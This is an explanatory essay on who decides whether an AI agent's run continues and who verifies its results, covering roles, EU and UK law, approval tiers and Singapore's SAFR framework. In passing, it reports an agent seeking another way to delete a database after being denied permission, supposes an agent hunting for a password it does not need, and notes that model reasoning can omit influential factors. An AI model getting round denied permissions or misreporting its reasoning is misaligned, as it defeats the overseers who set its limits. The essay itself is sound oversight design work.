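# Accountability when AI agents do the work: who decides whether to continue and who verifies the results

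## The two decisions in an agent's work, and what accountability means

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps with limited human input. Organisations use agents to write code, draft reports, answer customers' questions and prepare transactions. An employee who does such work usually decides when to continue and when to stop, checks her own results, and answers for them if her manager asks. When an agent takes over the steps, these responsibilities no longer fall to whoever does the work. Someone has to decide whether the agent may continue, and someone has to check its results. Either person may later have to explain what they decided.

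### How an agent works through a task

There is no consensus on what defines an agent, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues call software an agent only if it works in a loop, in which it plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and starts again. The agents they discuss run on a large language model, which produces the plans. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back. Reid and colleagues use verbs such as "plan" as shorthand for a pattern in the output and do not mean that the system has intentions.

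The harness is also where developers can add checkpoints, at which the agent must wait for someone to make a decision before continuing. How much the agent can do between checkpoints depends on two properties that IMDA treats separately. One is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. The other is its autonomy, the degree to which it chooses its own steps. An agent that can only read files cannot change them, however much autonomy it has. But even an agent that follows a strict script could spend the company's money if it has access to the bank account.

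*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) opens with an example from software development. A coding agent receives an issue, a written request for a change. It creates a branch, a separate version of the code where it can work without affecting the product. It writes the change, commits it under its own name and opens a pull request, which asks for the change to be merged into the main code. By then it may have repeatedly run the tests, read the failures and revised its work. A developer reads the changes, approves them and merges them. The change then goes to users, sometimes after a further approval. When it later fails in production, Farrag and Saber ask who was responsible for catching the problem and what record exists of whether anyone tried.

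### Whether to continue, and whether to accept

Two decisions recur in an agent's work. The continuation decision is whether a running task goes on, pauses, ends or restarts. The acceptance decision is whether a result may be used. It depends on verification, which means establishing by evidence that the result is correct and is what someone asked for.

Older automation theory pays too little attention to the second decision, whether to accept the result, to be enough for agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's run into specification, action and inspection, and bases its account of the human's role on the work of Thomas Sheridan, a human-factors researcher. Sheridan gave the supervisor of an automated system five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring the work, intervening when necessary, and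 learning for the next time. Accepting the result is not among them. A likely reason is that Sheridan's framework, as Baum and colleagues point out, was developed around physical systems with clear ground truth, where a supervisor can often check an instrument to see whether the process went right. Supervisors have no such instrument for a pull request or a drafted report.

The two decisions require different information. Whoever decides whether the agent should continue needs to know, in time to act, what it has done, what it is about to do, whether both are within its limits, and whether the next step is reversible. Whoever accepts the result compares it with the original request and needs evidence from outside the run, such as a test the agent did not write or a document it did not produce. A well-organized activity log is therefore useful for the first decision but provides little evidence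 for the second.

Whether an agent should continue and whether its work is acceptable can also have different answers. An agent can stay within every limit and still deliver code that solves the wrong problem. Another can do sound work and then start searching for a password that its task does not require, which is a reason to stop it at once but not necessarily to discard the work. The two decisions are easy to confuse because people often make both with one click. A person who approves an agent's plan mid-run accepts the plan and lets the run continue, but may have thought only about whether it should continue.

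When an action is irreversible, the timing of the two decisions is linked. Someone has to accept the action before the agent takes it, while the run waits. If the agent asks only afterward, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange notification rather than control.

A radiology example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) suggests why an organisation might give the two decisions to different people. A radiologist who judges an AI output to be wrong and a risk to the patient overrides it and changes the report. A clinical safety officer reviews emerging patterns of false positives and negatives, and a clinical lead can suspend use of the tool. The radiologist is trained to read the image but can't tell from one image that the tool has been failing across a department, while the safety officer can see that trend but would be poorly placed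 to overrule a reading. The parallel with agents is imperfect because the clinical lead suspends a service rather than one running task, but the same division of knowledge applies.

Organisations often leave the division of authority between people and agents unstated. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) observes that people specify the outcome they want from a long workflow far more clearly than who holds authority within it. A user may let an agent gather information and assume that the consequential decisions will come back to her. The paper adds that escalating a question to a person achieves nothing if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to answer it.

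### What accountability means

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) notes that accountability has no shared definition across disciplines. The most useful definition here comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) complained that the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its actions. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

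Each part of the definition excludes something that people commonly call accountability. Openness alone is not accountability, because making information available, such as an agent's complete activity log, does not oblige anyone in particular to examine it. Control is not accountability either, because orders, budgets and permissions direct conduct in advance, whereas accountability works through explanation after the fact. People who expect to explain themselves do tend to adjust their conduct beforehand, however. The consequences need only be possible, and they can be informal, such as a damaged reputation. Bovens acknowledges a dispute about whether consequences belong in the definition at all, but he includes them because, without the possibility of consequences, giving an account becomes a non-committal supply of information.

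Bovens was writing about European public bodies, and his forums include parliaments, courts, auditors and professional tribunals. A company that deploys an agent has to work out its own equivalents, perhaps an audit committee, a regulator or a customer. The definition still seems to apply in this setting. *No One to Blame* (2026) applies it directly to agentic AI, drawing on a later version in which developers and users explain a system's design and use to several kinds of forum.

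It would be hard to treat the agent itself as the accountable actor. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that in too many cases people can neither question today's AI nor enter into a discussion with it, let alone sanction it. People can ask a language model to explain its answer, but Mirsky and colleagues cite evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit factors that influenced the answer. Sanctioning an agent is harder still, because, as Reid and colleagues point out, agents' identities are transient and dismissal and liability have no effect on them. They conclude that each agent needs an identifiable party who answers for its actions, for the business process it carries out and for the guardrails around it.

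### Authority, causation and liability

In everyday speech, "responsible" can refer to at least four things. Authority is the right to permit or refuse an action. Causal responsibility belongs to anyone whose acts or omissions produced the outcome. Legal liability falls on whoever the law requires to pay or bear a penalty. Accountability, in Bovens's sense, belongs to whoever must explain the matter to a forum. Translation adds to the confusion, as Bovens lists French, German, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese among the languages with no exact equivalent of "accountability".

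In this hypothetical case, all four fall to different parties. An engineer at a software firm sets an agent's permissions too broadly, and overnight the agent deletes a customer's records. The engineer's mistake caused the loss, and the agent's command was the final step. Only the database manager had the authority to permit deletions, and nobody asked her. The head of operations is accountable to the board's audit committee, which requires him to explain the loss and can question him and cut his bonus. The firm is liable to the customer and owes it compensation under their contract.

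Real cases are more complicated, because one person can be accountable to several others. The engineer will presumably have to explain himself to his own manager. Bovens describes such chains, where each middle manager is an actor towards those above and a forum for those below. The question of who is accountable is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies to whom and for what.

Baum and colleagues argue that the person on whose behalf an agent acts must answer for it regardless of fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The head of operations must therefore answer for a setting he never saw, though this may seem unfair. Bovens supplies the necessary limit, since he finds it morally awkward to punish people for their position. He gives the example of the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, where the director who ordered secret accounts,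 the finance head who condoned them and a statistician who merely processed data did not deserve the same treatment. The two views are compatible if the duty to answer depends on a person's position and any penalty depends on what that person did or neglected.

### Owner, operator and reviewer

Three roles follow from these distinctions. The owner is the named person who decides what an agent may be used for and within which limits. The operator is the named person in charge of a particular run and can let it continue or stop it. The reviewer checks a proposal or a result and accepts, changes or rejects it. A proposal is any action, plan or piece of work that an agent submits for a decision before it takes effect. The operator therefore makes the continuation decision and the reviewer makes the acceptance decision, both within the owner's limits. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight to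 be assigned for high-risk systems.

Companies already divide the work along similar lines, under other names. IMDA describes an application at PwC Singapore where three agents draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the purpose is appropriate and remains accountable for responsible use and for having human oversight in place. Subject specialists review each draft for accuracy and completeness before anyone relies on it. Separate teams advise on risk and maintain the system. PwC's list has no operator in the sense used here. That gap may be harmless for this application, because drafts arrive in seconds and there is almost no time to interrupt the agents, but it matters more when an agent works for hours.

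One person can hold more than one role. Someone who sets a coding agent to work on her own project may be owner, operator and reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that agents which ask their users for approval blur the line between user and overseer. A person who wants the task finished is then also judging whether it should stop, which makes the judgment less detached.

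### In the loop and on the loop

An agent waits for a person "in the loop" before continuing, while a person "on the loop" watches it work and can intervene. These spatial terms are vague, so Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use a causal test instead. A person is in the loop, as a "gate", if the process cannot produce its output without her contribution. She is on the loop, as a "switch", if the output arrives by default and she can prevent or change it. For example, if she goes to lunch, an action that requires her approval waits until she returns, but an action that she can only veto within a short window goes ahead.

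A person's control can differ from one step to the next. Baum and Laux imagine a car whose driver is in the loop for lane changes, which need the driver's confirmation, and on the loop for the route, which the car picks unless the driver overrides it. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to correct, so watching it gives the driver no control. Someone who adjusted the braking thresholds beforehand did have influence. An agent's owner is in the same position, because the owner sets limits before the run and can revise them after seeing how it went.

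Baum and Laux argue that having a person in the loop is not necessarily safer. Someone who must click "approve" for every decision, and does so without judgement, takes part in each decision but oversees nothing, while a well-prepared observer with the means to intervene may protect people better. Such approval is nominal review, meaning review that is recorded as done but would not have caught a serious error. Some evidence supports this concern. In an experiment reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, where the AI developer Anthropic argues for automating such approvals, human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

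Baum and Laux also see a conflict when the person in the loop is the only overseer, because she is supervising a process she takes part in. If no one else is available on the front line, they suggest having an independent person one level higher look at patterns across many decisions.

### A constructed example: supplier payments

The following example is constructed. An agent proposes 400 supplier payments a day, two people review them, and a finance manager owns the process.

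The agent only proposes payments, and none takes effect until a reviewer accepts it, so the two reviewers are in the loop for every payment. They judge whether each payment is correct. Whether the agent should keep running is a separate question, and the reviewers may be badly placed to answer it. Suppose the agent began proposing that payments for several suppliers go to the same new bank account. Each payment might look plausible by itself, and if the proposals were split between the two reviewers, both might miss the repetition. An operator watching the whole run might notice it. The example so far has no operator, and no forum to which the finance manager would have to explain a wrong payment.

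## Naming the people in charge and giving them the means to act

Gaps like the missing operator and forum in the payments example are hard to notice while people discuss an agent in general terms, but they become obvious once someone lists the events in the workflow and puts a name beside each one.

### A table of roles

An organisation can assign the roles by listing every event in the workflow in order, including unwanted events, such as a stop, and events that originate elsewhere, such as a new version of the model. The list should show who may authorise, check and stop each event. Each entry should be a person with a deputy. If an entry is "the finance team", each member may expect another to act.

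Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggested a similar record for the agent itself in a call for evidence opened on 8 October 2026. Deployers would register each agent to an owner, with a defined purpose and a set of permissions and capabilities. These details can go at the top of the table.

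The table below continues the constructed example, with the accounts supervisor as the operator and the company's audit committee as the forum that can question the finance manager. A real table would give names instead of job titles.

| Event (constructed example) | Who may authorise it | Who checks it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts its daily run | Operator | Operator, against the finance manager's limits | Operator |
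| It proposes a payment to a known supplier | Either reviewer | The same reviewer, against the invoice and the order | Either reviewer |
| It proposes a payment to a new or changed bank account | One reviewer | The other reviewer, who phones the supplier on a number already on file | Either reviewer |
| It proposes a payment for something the finance manager ordered | Either reviewer | Financial controller, who does not report to the finance manager | Financial controller |
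| It leaves an invoice out of its proposals | Nobody | Operator, from a weekly list of unpaid invoices | Operator, by adding the invoice by hand |
| Someone wants to raise its payment limit or give it a new tool | Finance manager | Head of IT security | Head of IT security |
| The provider supplies a new model | Finance manager | Operator, on old invoices with known outcomes | Operator |
| The run restarts after a stop | Finance manager | Operator, who confirms that the cause is gone | Operator |

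The row about omitted invoices is the easiest to forget. The reviewers can reject any of the 400 proposals they receive, but they never see an invoice that the agent leaves out. A small supplier could go unpaid for weeks even though nobody decided to withhold payment.

The finance manager's own orders need a separate row because the reviewers work for her. The software lets them refuse a payment for something she bought, but they may not want to. The financial controller has less to lose by refusing.

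### What a name needs behind it

A completed table can still mean little in practice. The privacy professionals' association IAPP describes companies that point to an organisational chart when they have to document human oversight, and assume that it is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether the accounts supervisor could stop the agent at short notice or would dare to do so.

The people in charge first need the authority to act, including protection from punishment for using it. In 2019 the ICO held that human reviewers need the authority to override an AI system's output and the confidence that nobody will penalise them for it, as Data Protection Report (2019) noted. Suppose the operator in the constructed example stops the run at three o'clock because something looks odd. A hundred suppliers get their money a day late, one of them charges a fee, and the problem turns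 out to be harmless. If her bonus depends on punctual payment, she will hesitate next time. The owner can prevent this by stating in writing beforehand that a stop in good faith will not count against the person who made it, even if the suspicion was wrong. Asking when someone last stopped the agent, and what happened to that person afterwards, can help show whether people are free to intervene, although an agent that nobody has ever stopped may simply have run well.

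The operator has to understand the specific agent she oversees. She needs to know which accounts it can reach, what kinds of mistakes it tends to make, and what stopping it does to payments already on their way to the bank. An accountant with thirty years' experience may know none of this on her first day with the agent. The operator doesn't need to know how the provider trained the model.

She also needs time, both in her working day and before the action takes effect. An operator with four other duties will check the agent when those duties allow. Even an operator with no other duties cannot stop a transfer that leaves the bank two seconds after the agent requests it.

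Her information should come from somewhere other than the agent's own summary. In the payments example, the harness could list every action as it happens, and the bank's portal would show what has left the account. If the two disagree, she has a reason to stop the run. If she sees only the agent's progress report, she may never find out about the discrepancy.

Finally, whoever checks the work should not be the person who requested it. Accountants have long separated the employee who orders goods from the one who pays for them, because a person who wants something is a poor judge of whether the company should buy it. A developer working alone with a coding agent cannot fully separate requesting from checking, but she can ask a colleague to look at the few steps she could not undo.

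A person can have all of this and still do the wrong job if nobody has told her what the job is. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several purposes that a human can serve in an automated process, including correcting errors, slowing the process down, treating the people affected with dignity, and taking the liability. Someone who is there to correct errors needs time and information, whereas someone who is there to take the liability needs neither. An organisation that has not chosen between these purposes can easily end up with the cheaper arrangement.

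Crootof, Kaminski and Price also warn that pairing a human with a machine creates new weaknesses, which policymakers can miss when they add a human to supply judgement and expect to get the strengths of both. For instance, the machine may hand control to someone who has not been following what it did. The three scholars therefore want the law to regulate the human and the machine as one system. A company that fills in a table of roles should likewise ask whether each operator can do what the table assigns her, given the agent and screen she works with.

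### One owner, many approvals or divided responsibility

People disagree about how to divide responsibility among those named. One view is that a single named owner should answer for everything the agent does. Amazon has adopted a version of this view. In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued that the person who deploys an agent is responsible for what it does, even without approving each step. For example, if an agent writes and runs a script that causes an outage, the employee who deployed the agent is responsible. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports his reasons.

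Brandwine thinks people who approve an agent's actions all day do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. He compares them to emergency room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but respond to fewer after weeks of false alarms, until they miss a real emergency. Instead of relying on such approvals, Amazon tracks ownership through the whole workflow. Each agent has its own identity, and the activity log records that an agent acted on a person's behalf rather than that the person acted. Amazon also restricts agents with fixed prohibitions on destructive actions, a maximum set of privileges for each agent, and narrower permissions that depend on the task.

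One of Brandwine's examples shows how hard it is for an owner to set those limits well. An agent told to upgrade a database may decide to delete and recreate it. If it is denied permission to delete the database, it looks for another way to do it. Brandwine reports much better results when people explain to the agent why the action would do damage, but he gives no figures. Amazon sells services for building agents, so it has an interest in a rule that lets them run without waiting.

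One person who owns hundreds of agents can reasonably be held accountable for them even if she cannot know what each one does. If she owned 300 agents and spent an entire eight-hour day checking them, she would have 96 seconds for each, so it would be unfair to expect her to have noticed one bad script. But she, or someone above her, decided to run 300 agents and could have run fewer or given them less access.

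An owner who doesn't know what her agents did can tell an audit committee little. A reasonable limit is that nobody should own more agents than she can explain. For each one, she should be able to state its purpose, what it can access, what has gone wrong with it and who would stop it. One explanation might cover fifty agents with the same task and permissions, while five very different agents could be too many for one owner.

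Others would have a person approve every consequential step. This has a clear advantage when a step is irreversible, because the person can prevent the harm by refusing. It works less well in a case the ICO describes in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated recruitment. An employer's tool rates job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager has been trained to review all the scores and has access to every applicant's answers, but in practice concentrates on the green applicants and rejects the red ones after a glance. Although the manager formally makes these rejections, the tool's ratings determine them, and the ICO treats them as solely automated.

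Most of the employers that the ICO dealt with believed their tools merely supported decisions, but the regulator's evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. IBM, in a statement that The Next Web cites, warns that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". The phrase fits the treatment of the red applicants, because the hiring manager's click makes it look as if the employer considered them, and any who complained would be told that a person had made the decision.

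A third group would divide responsibility between the provider, the deployer and the user according to what each controls, so that nobody has to answer for something beyond their influence. The ICO leans this way on one point. The law blog Inside Privacy reports that it doubts end users can always carry the burden of governance, so suppliers may have to build in robust controls before deployment. The law firm Burges Salmon advises companies to define who is the controller and who is the processor of personal data at each stage of an agent's chain of tools. In data protection law, the controller decides why and how to use the data, and the processor handles it on the controller's behalf.

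In a hypothetical case, a retailer gives its customer-service agent access to all customer records, although the agent needs only order numbers. Overnight, the provider changes the model. The next morning, a customer types a confusing request, and the agent replies with someone else's home address. The provider controlled the model, the retailer controlled the access and the customer chose the words, so each can blame the other two. The person whose address leaked has probably never heard of the provider and needs somebody who will take their call.

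Dividing responsibility helps settle who must repair what and who pays whom, although providers' terms of service may already have settled much of that in the providers' favour. It is less helpful to an outsider who wants to know who is responsible. The retailer should name one owner who answers to the people affected and can then pursue the provider under the contract. Steps that nobody can reverse should also need a person's approval, provided that the approver has the means to refuse. Amazon's position is compatible with most of this, since an owner who answers for an agent can still make some of its actions wait for approval.

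### The EU AI Act

European law also divides the work between provider and deployer, at least for AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

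Two further requirements closely match the acceptance decision and the continuation decision. The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and she must be able to interrupt the system through a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". Bringing an agent to a safe state can take some work. If an operator halts a payments agent halfway through a batch, someone has to be able to tell which payments have already gone out.

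Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. This covers less than an operator needs. Time presumably counts as support, but the provision contains no protection from penalties and no rule that separates the overseer from whoever requested the work. Deployers otherwise remain free to organise their own resources. However, if they have reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk within the meaning of the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

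The strictest rule, in Article 14(5), applies to remote biometric identification, such as a system that picks a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second person who only reads and countersigns the first one's conclusion verifies very little. Recital 73 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, still allows the verifiers to come from the same organisation and to include the person operating the system.

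The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a wrong match can make someone lose their liberty or their right to stay, so the exception removes the second check where people may need it most.

Deployers have more time than the original Act gave them. The law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, the regulation postponed the high-risk obligations by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, it postponed them by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

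How authorities will test compliance is still open. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. The hiring manager who glances at red applicants, for example, would pass a checklist item on whether a trained person reviews each case, but would probably fail an experiment in which testers planted a strong applicant among them.

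### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

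National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that a European data protection authority recently fined a platform after complaints from 171 people. The platform's system had deactivated the accounts of people who earned money through it when it detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and no human assessed the cases. The company can still appeal. This appears to be the case behind the 825 million euro fine on Uber that *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) mentions.

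Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might hope to escape it by having an employee click on each result, or by leaving the last step to another firm. The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with the second possibility in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. It sold a woman's score to a bank, which refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. It reasoned that the woman would otherwise have a gap in her protection, since the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing.

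The judgment affects agents that pass their results to other agents or to people. If one agent rates applicants for a lease and a landlord's employee nearly always follows the rating, the rating may already be the decision, and the company that runs the agent cannot rely on the employee's approval to make it a human one. According to National Law Review, a nominal review or routine approval is unlikely to be sufficient. The ICO gave a similar warning in 2019, when the GDPR still applied in the UK: if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

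### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

The UK has since written this test into statute. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaces Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and allows the government to settle particular cases by regulation.

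The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), describes meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). A human reviews every decision about a person while the outcome can still change, has the discretion and authority to alter the decision, understands the system's logic and limitations, and takes the relevant data into account. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count either, because it happens long before anyone knows whom the system will affect.

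This creates a problem for Amazon's approach when an agent makes significant decisions about people. An owner who set the agent's limits, gave it an identity and is accountable for it has still not taken part in the individual decision. In the UK the decision would then be solely automated. That is often lawful, because the new Act permits such decisions more widely than the old Article 22 did and keeps tight restrictions mainly for sensitive data, such as health data. But the organisation must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. The ICO stresses in *What are the ADM safeguards?* that this intervention comes after the decision and cannot replace human involvement in making it.

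So a UK employer that uses an AI agent for recruitment can either have someone genuinely consider every applicant, including those with low scores, or admit that the agent decides and provide the safeguards. Admitting it is more honest than having someone hurriedly approve the agent's decisions, and perhaps better for applicants, who at least learn that they can object.

The same Act applies a weaker test to the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an official could have intervened but never looked at it.

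The ICO's guidance may also change. Its consultation closed on 29 May 2026, with final guidance planned for the summer. The statutory code of practice is not expected to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Courts will have to take the code into account, which they need not do with ordinary guidance.

### Agents that fall outside these rules

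The AI Act's provisions on human oversight do not apply to many agents, perhaps most of those used in offices. The high-risk duties depend on what a system is for, so an agent that writes code, drafts market research or tidies a company's files will usually not be high-risk, however much damage it could do. The duties also exclude people who use an agent for purely private purposes. But the same agent can come under the rules when its job changes. IAPP contrasts a chat interface that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants. A manager who asks a general-purpose agent to sort a folder of CVs may bring it under the high-risk rules with that one request.

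Article 22 and its UK replacement apply only to significant decisions about individual people. An agent that deletes a production database makes no decision about a person. Under the ICO's draft guidance, neither does a system that only applies a simple rule that a human set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts.

The hypothetical payments agent also falls mostly outside these provisions. Paying suppliers is not a listed high-risk use, and most of the suppliers are companies. But some may be self-employed, and whether a plumber gets paid this month affects her financial circumstances. The ICO lists such effects among the things that can make a decision significant. A human takes part if a reviewer considers her invoice and rejects it, but not if the agent evaluates her records and leaves the invoice out. The provisions might then apply, even though nobody at the company noticed the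 omission. The operator would see such a case in the weekly list of unpaid invoices.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* covers agents of every kind, but it is voluntary. The government launched it on 22 January 2026 as guidance recommending technical and other measures (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The current version dates from 20 May 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that it added best practices and case studies on multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias. One of the framework's four parts is making humans meaningfully accountable. The others are limiting risks in advance, technical controls and end-user responsibility.

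The framework distinguishes end users who only deal with an agent from those who use one in their own work. According to an article about the January version on the legal news platform Conventus Law, people in the first group need to know that they are dealing with an agent, what its limits are and which human they can contact, while those in the second mainly need training. In the payments example, the plumber would get a phone number for someone who can look up her invoice, and the two reviewers would learn how the agent tends to go wrong before they accept their first payment.

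## Choosing which steps must wait for a person

The table of roles lists a person for every event in the payments example, but making every step wait for that person would be impractical. Before the agent proposes a single payment, it may open the invoice, search for the order, read the supplier's record and fill in a form. If each of these steps needed approval, the two reviewers would spend most of their day approving routine actions such as opening a file.

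### Sorting actions by their possible effects

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, sorts an agent's actions into tiers by impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run without a person. Medium-risk actions also go ahead, but the operator is told about them. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB gives banks four criteria: customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty.

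Whether a step can be undone often depends on preparation. A deleted file can be restored if the server made a backup an hour earlier, but not if no backup exists. R-fx Networks' *Action tiers*, which documents a security tool for web servers, describes two precautions for destructive steps such as cleaning a file. The tool writes a backup before it changes anything, and a person still has to confirm each operation.

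The worst plausible outcome is a better guide to the size of the loss than the usual one. A mistake by the payments agent may usually lead to a late fee, but the same permission could let it send a six-figure sum to a fraudster.

Companies are likely to underestimate losses that fall on other people. If an agent wrongly emails 3,000 customers that their contracts have ended, the company may count only the day it spends apologizing, although some customers will already have signed with a competitor. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that affected people may never have delegated anything to the agent, and that they need their own ways to learn of a decision, contest it and obtain a remedy. The threshold for requiring a checkpoint should therefore be lower for steps that affect outsiders.

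Whether a step is new matters because nobody has a record to go by the first time an agent uses a tool or pays an account. By default, the R-fx tool refuses any command that does not match a listed type.

Small actions can also add up. An agent with permission to refund up to $50 without approval can give away $20,000 in 400 refunds, none of which would look alarming. Checks on individual actions are necessary, as *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes, but some checks must consider the sequence of actions. A running total is harder to keep when several agents work at once. Suppose they share a daily limit of $50,000, have spent $45,000 of it, and two of them each request $4,000 at the same moment. Either request alone fits within the limit, but together they exceed it by $3,000. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes MasuGate, a system that ties each permission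 to an update of the shared record, so an agent never holds a permission it could reuse later.

A step should wait for a person if it raises a serious concern on any one criterion. If the company averaged its ratings across the criteria, an email that leaks a customer's diagnosis might go out without review because it costs nothing to send and the agent has sent thousands of emails before.

### Attaching the rule to the action

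The same agent can read an invoice and, a second later, change the account that receives the money. Letting trusted agents run freely and making untrusted ones wait would be simpler than classifying each step, but it would treat both actions the same way. AWS's development tool, Kiro, has a supervised mode, in which a person reviews each action, and an autopilot mode, which gives the agent full autonomy for trusted workflows. This switch is convenient, but by itself it applies one level of trust to everything in the workflow.

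The technical form of an action is also a poor guide to whether it should wait for a person, so the rule has to depend on what the action would do. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. A typed command is often easier to audit than a click, but it usually carries more direct authority over files and networks.

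The approval rule also has to be enforced outside the agent. If a company only instructs the agent to ask before it pays anyone, it depends on the model to follow that instruction every time. AWS recommends writing the approval tiers as policies that a gateway enforces before the agent can act. The gateway needs more options than allowing or blocking an action. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) lists six possible outcomes for a proposed action, including a request for more evidence, a hold for approval and a deferral when the situation is uncertain.

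An approval should cover exactly what the reviewer saw. If she approves a $900 payment to one supplier and the software records only that she approved "the payment", a later step could change the amount or the account. *CAVA* (2026) proposes that software translate each action into a standard form, compute a fingerprint from it, and attach the approval to that fingerprint. Harmless differences in wording then do not trigger a second review, but a new account number should change the fingerprint and send the payment back to the reviewer.

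### Singapore's runtime framework for finance

The financial sector has a detailed design for such rules, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published it with financial institutions and technology companies on 3 July 2026. "Runtime" means the moment when an agent tries to act.

Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components. The first verifies that a proposed action comes from a registered agent. The second, a controls repository, holds the institution's rules, drawn from sources such as regulation, internal policy and the user's mandate. The third, a "disposition engine", compares the action with the relevant rules and executes, denies, escalates or observes it. Observing an action means letting it proceed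 but flagging it for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore. The fourth, an audit log, records every decision in a form that reveals tampering.

A person decides only the escalated cases. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* likens the checkpoint to four-eyes approval, the banking practice of having a second person check a transaction, except that code does the second person's check. Much of the human judgement therefore moves to whoever writes the rules. If the payments company set its escalation threshold at $50,000, its reviewers might not see a fraudulent $49,000 invoice until after it was paid.

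Institutions can install the checkpoint by having the agent produce a record before each proposed action, or by having a gateway intercept the calls that an existing agent makes to other systems. The gateway seems safer if the agent fails to declare something, but it can only stop calls that pass through it.

SAFR is voluntary. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. Charltons Quantum still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because earlier MAS frameworks also began as voluntary guidance and now shape supervision. MAS has since released an open-source version for firms to experiment with, as Tan (2026) reports in *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*.

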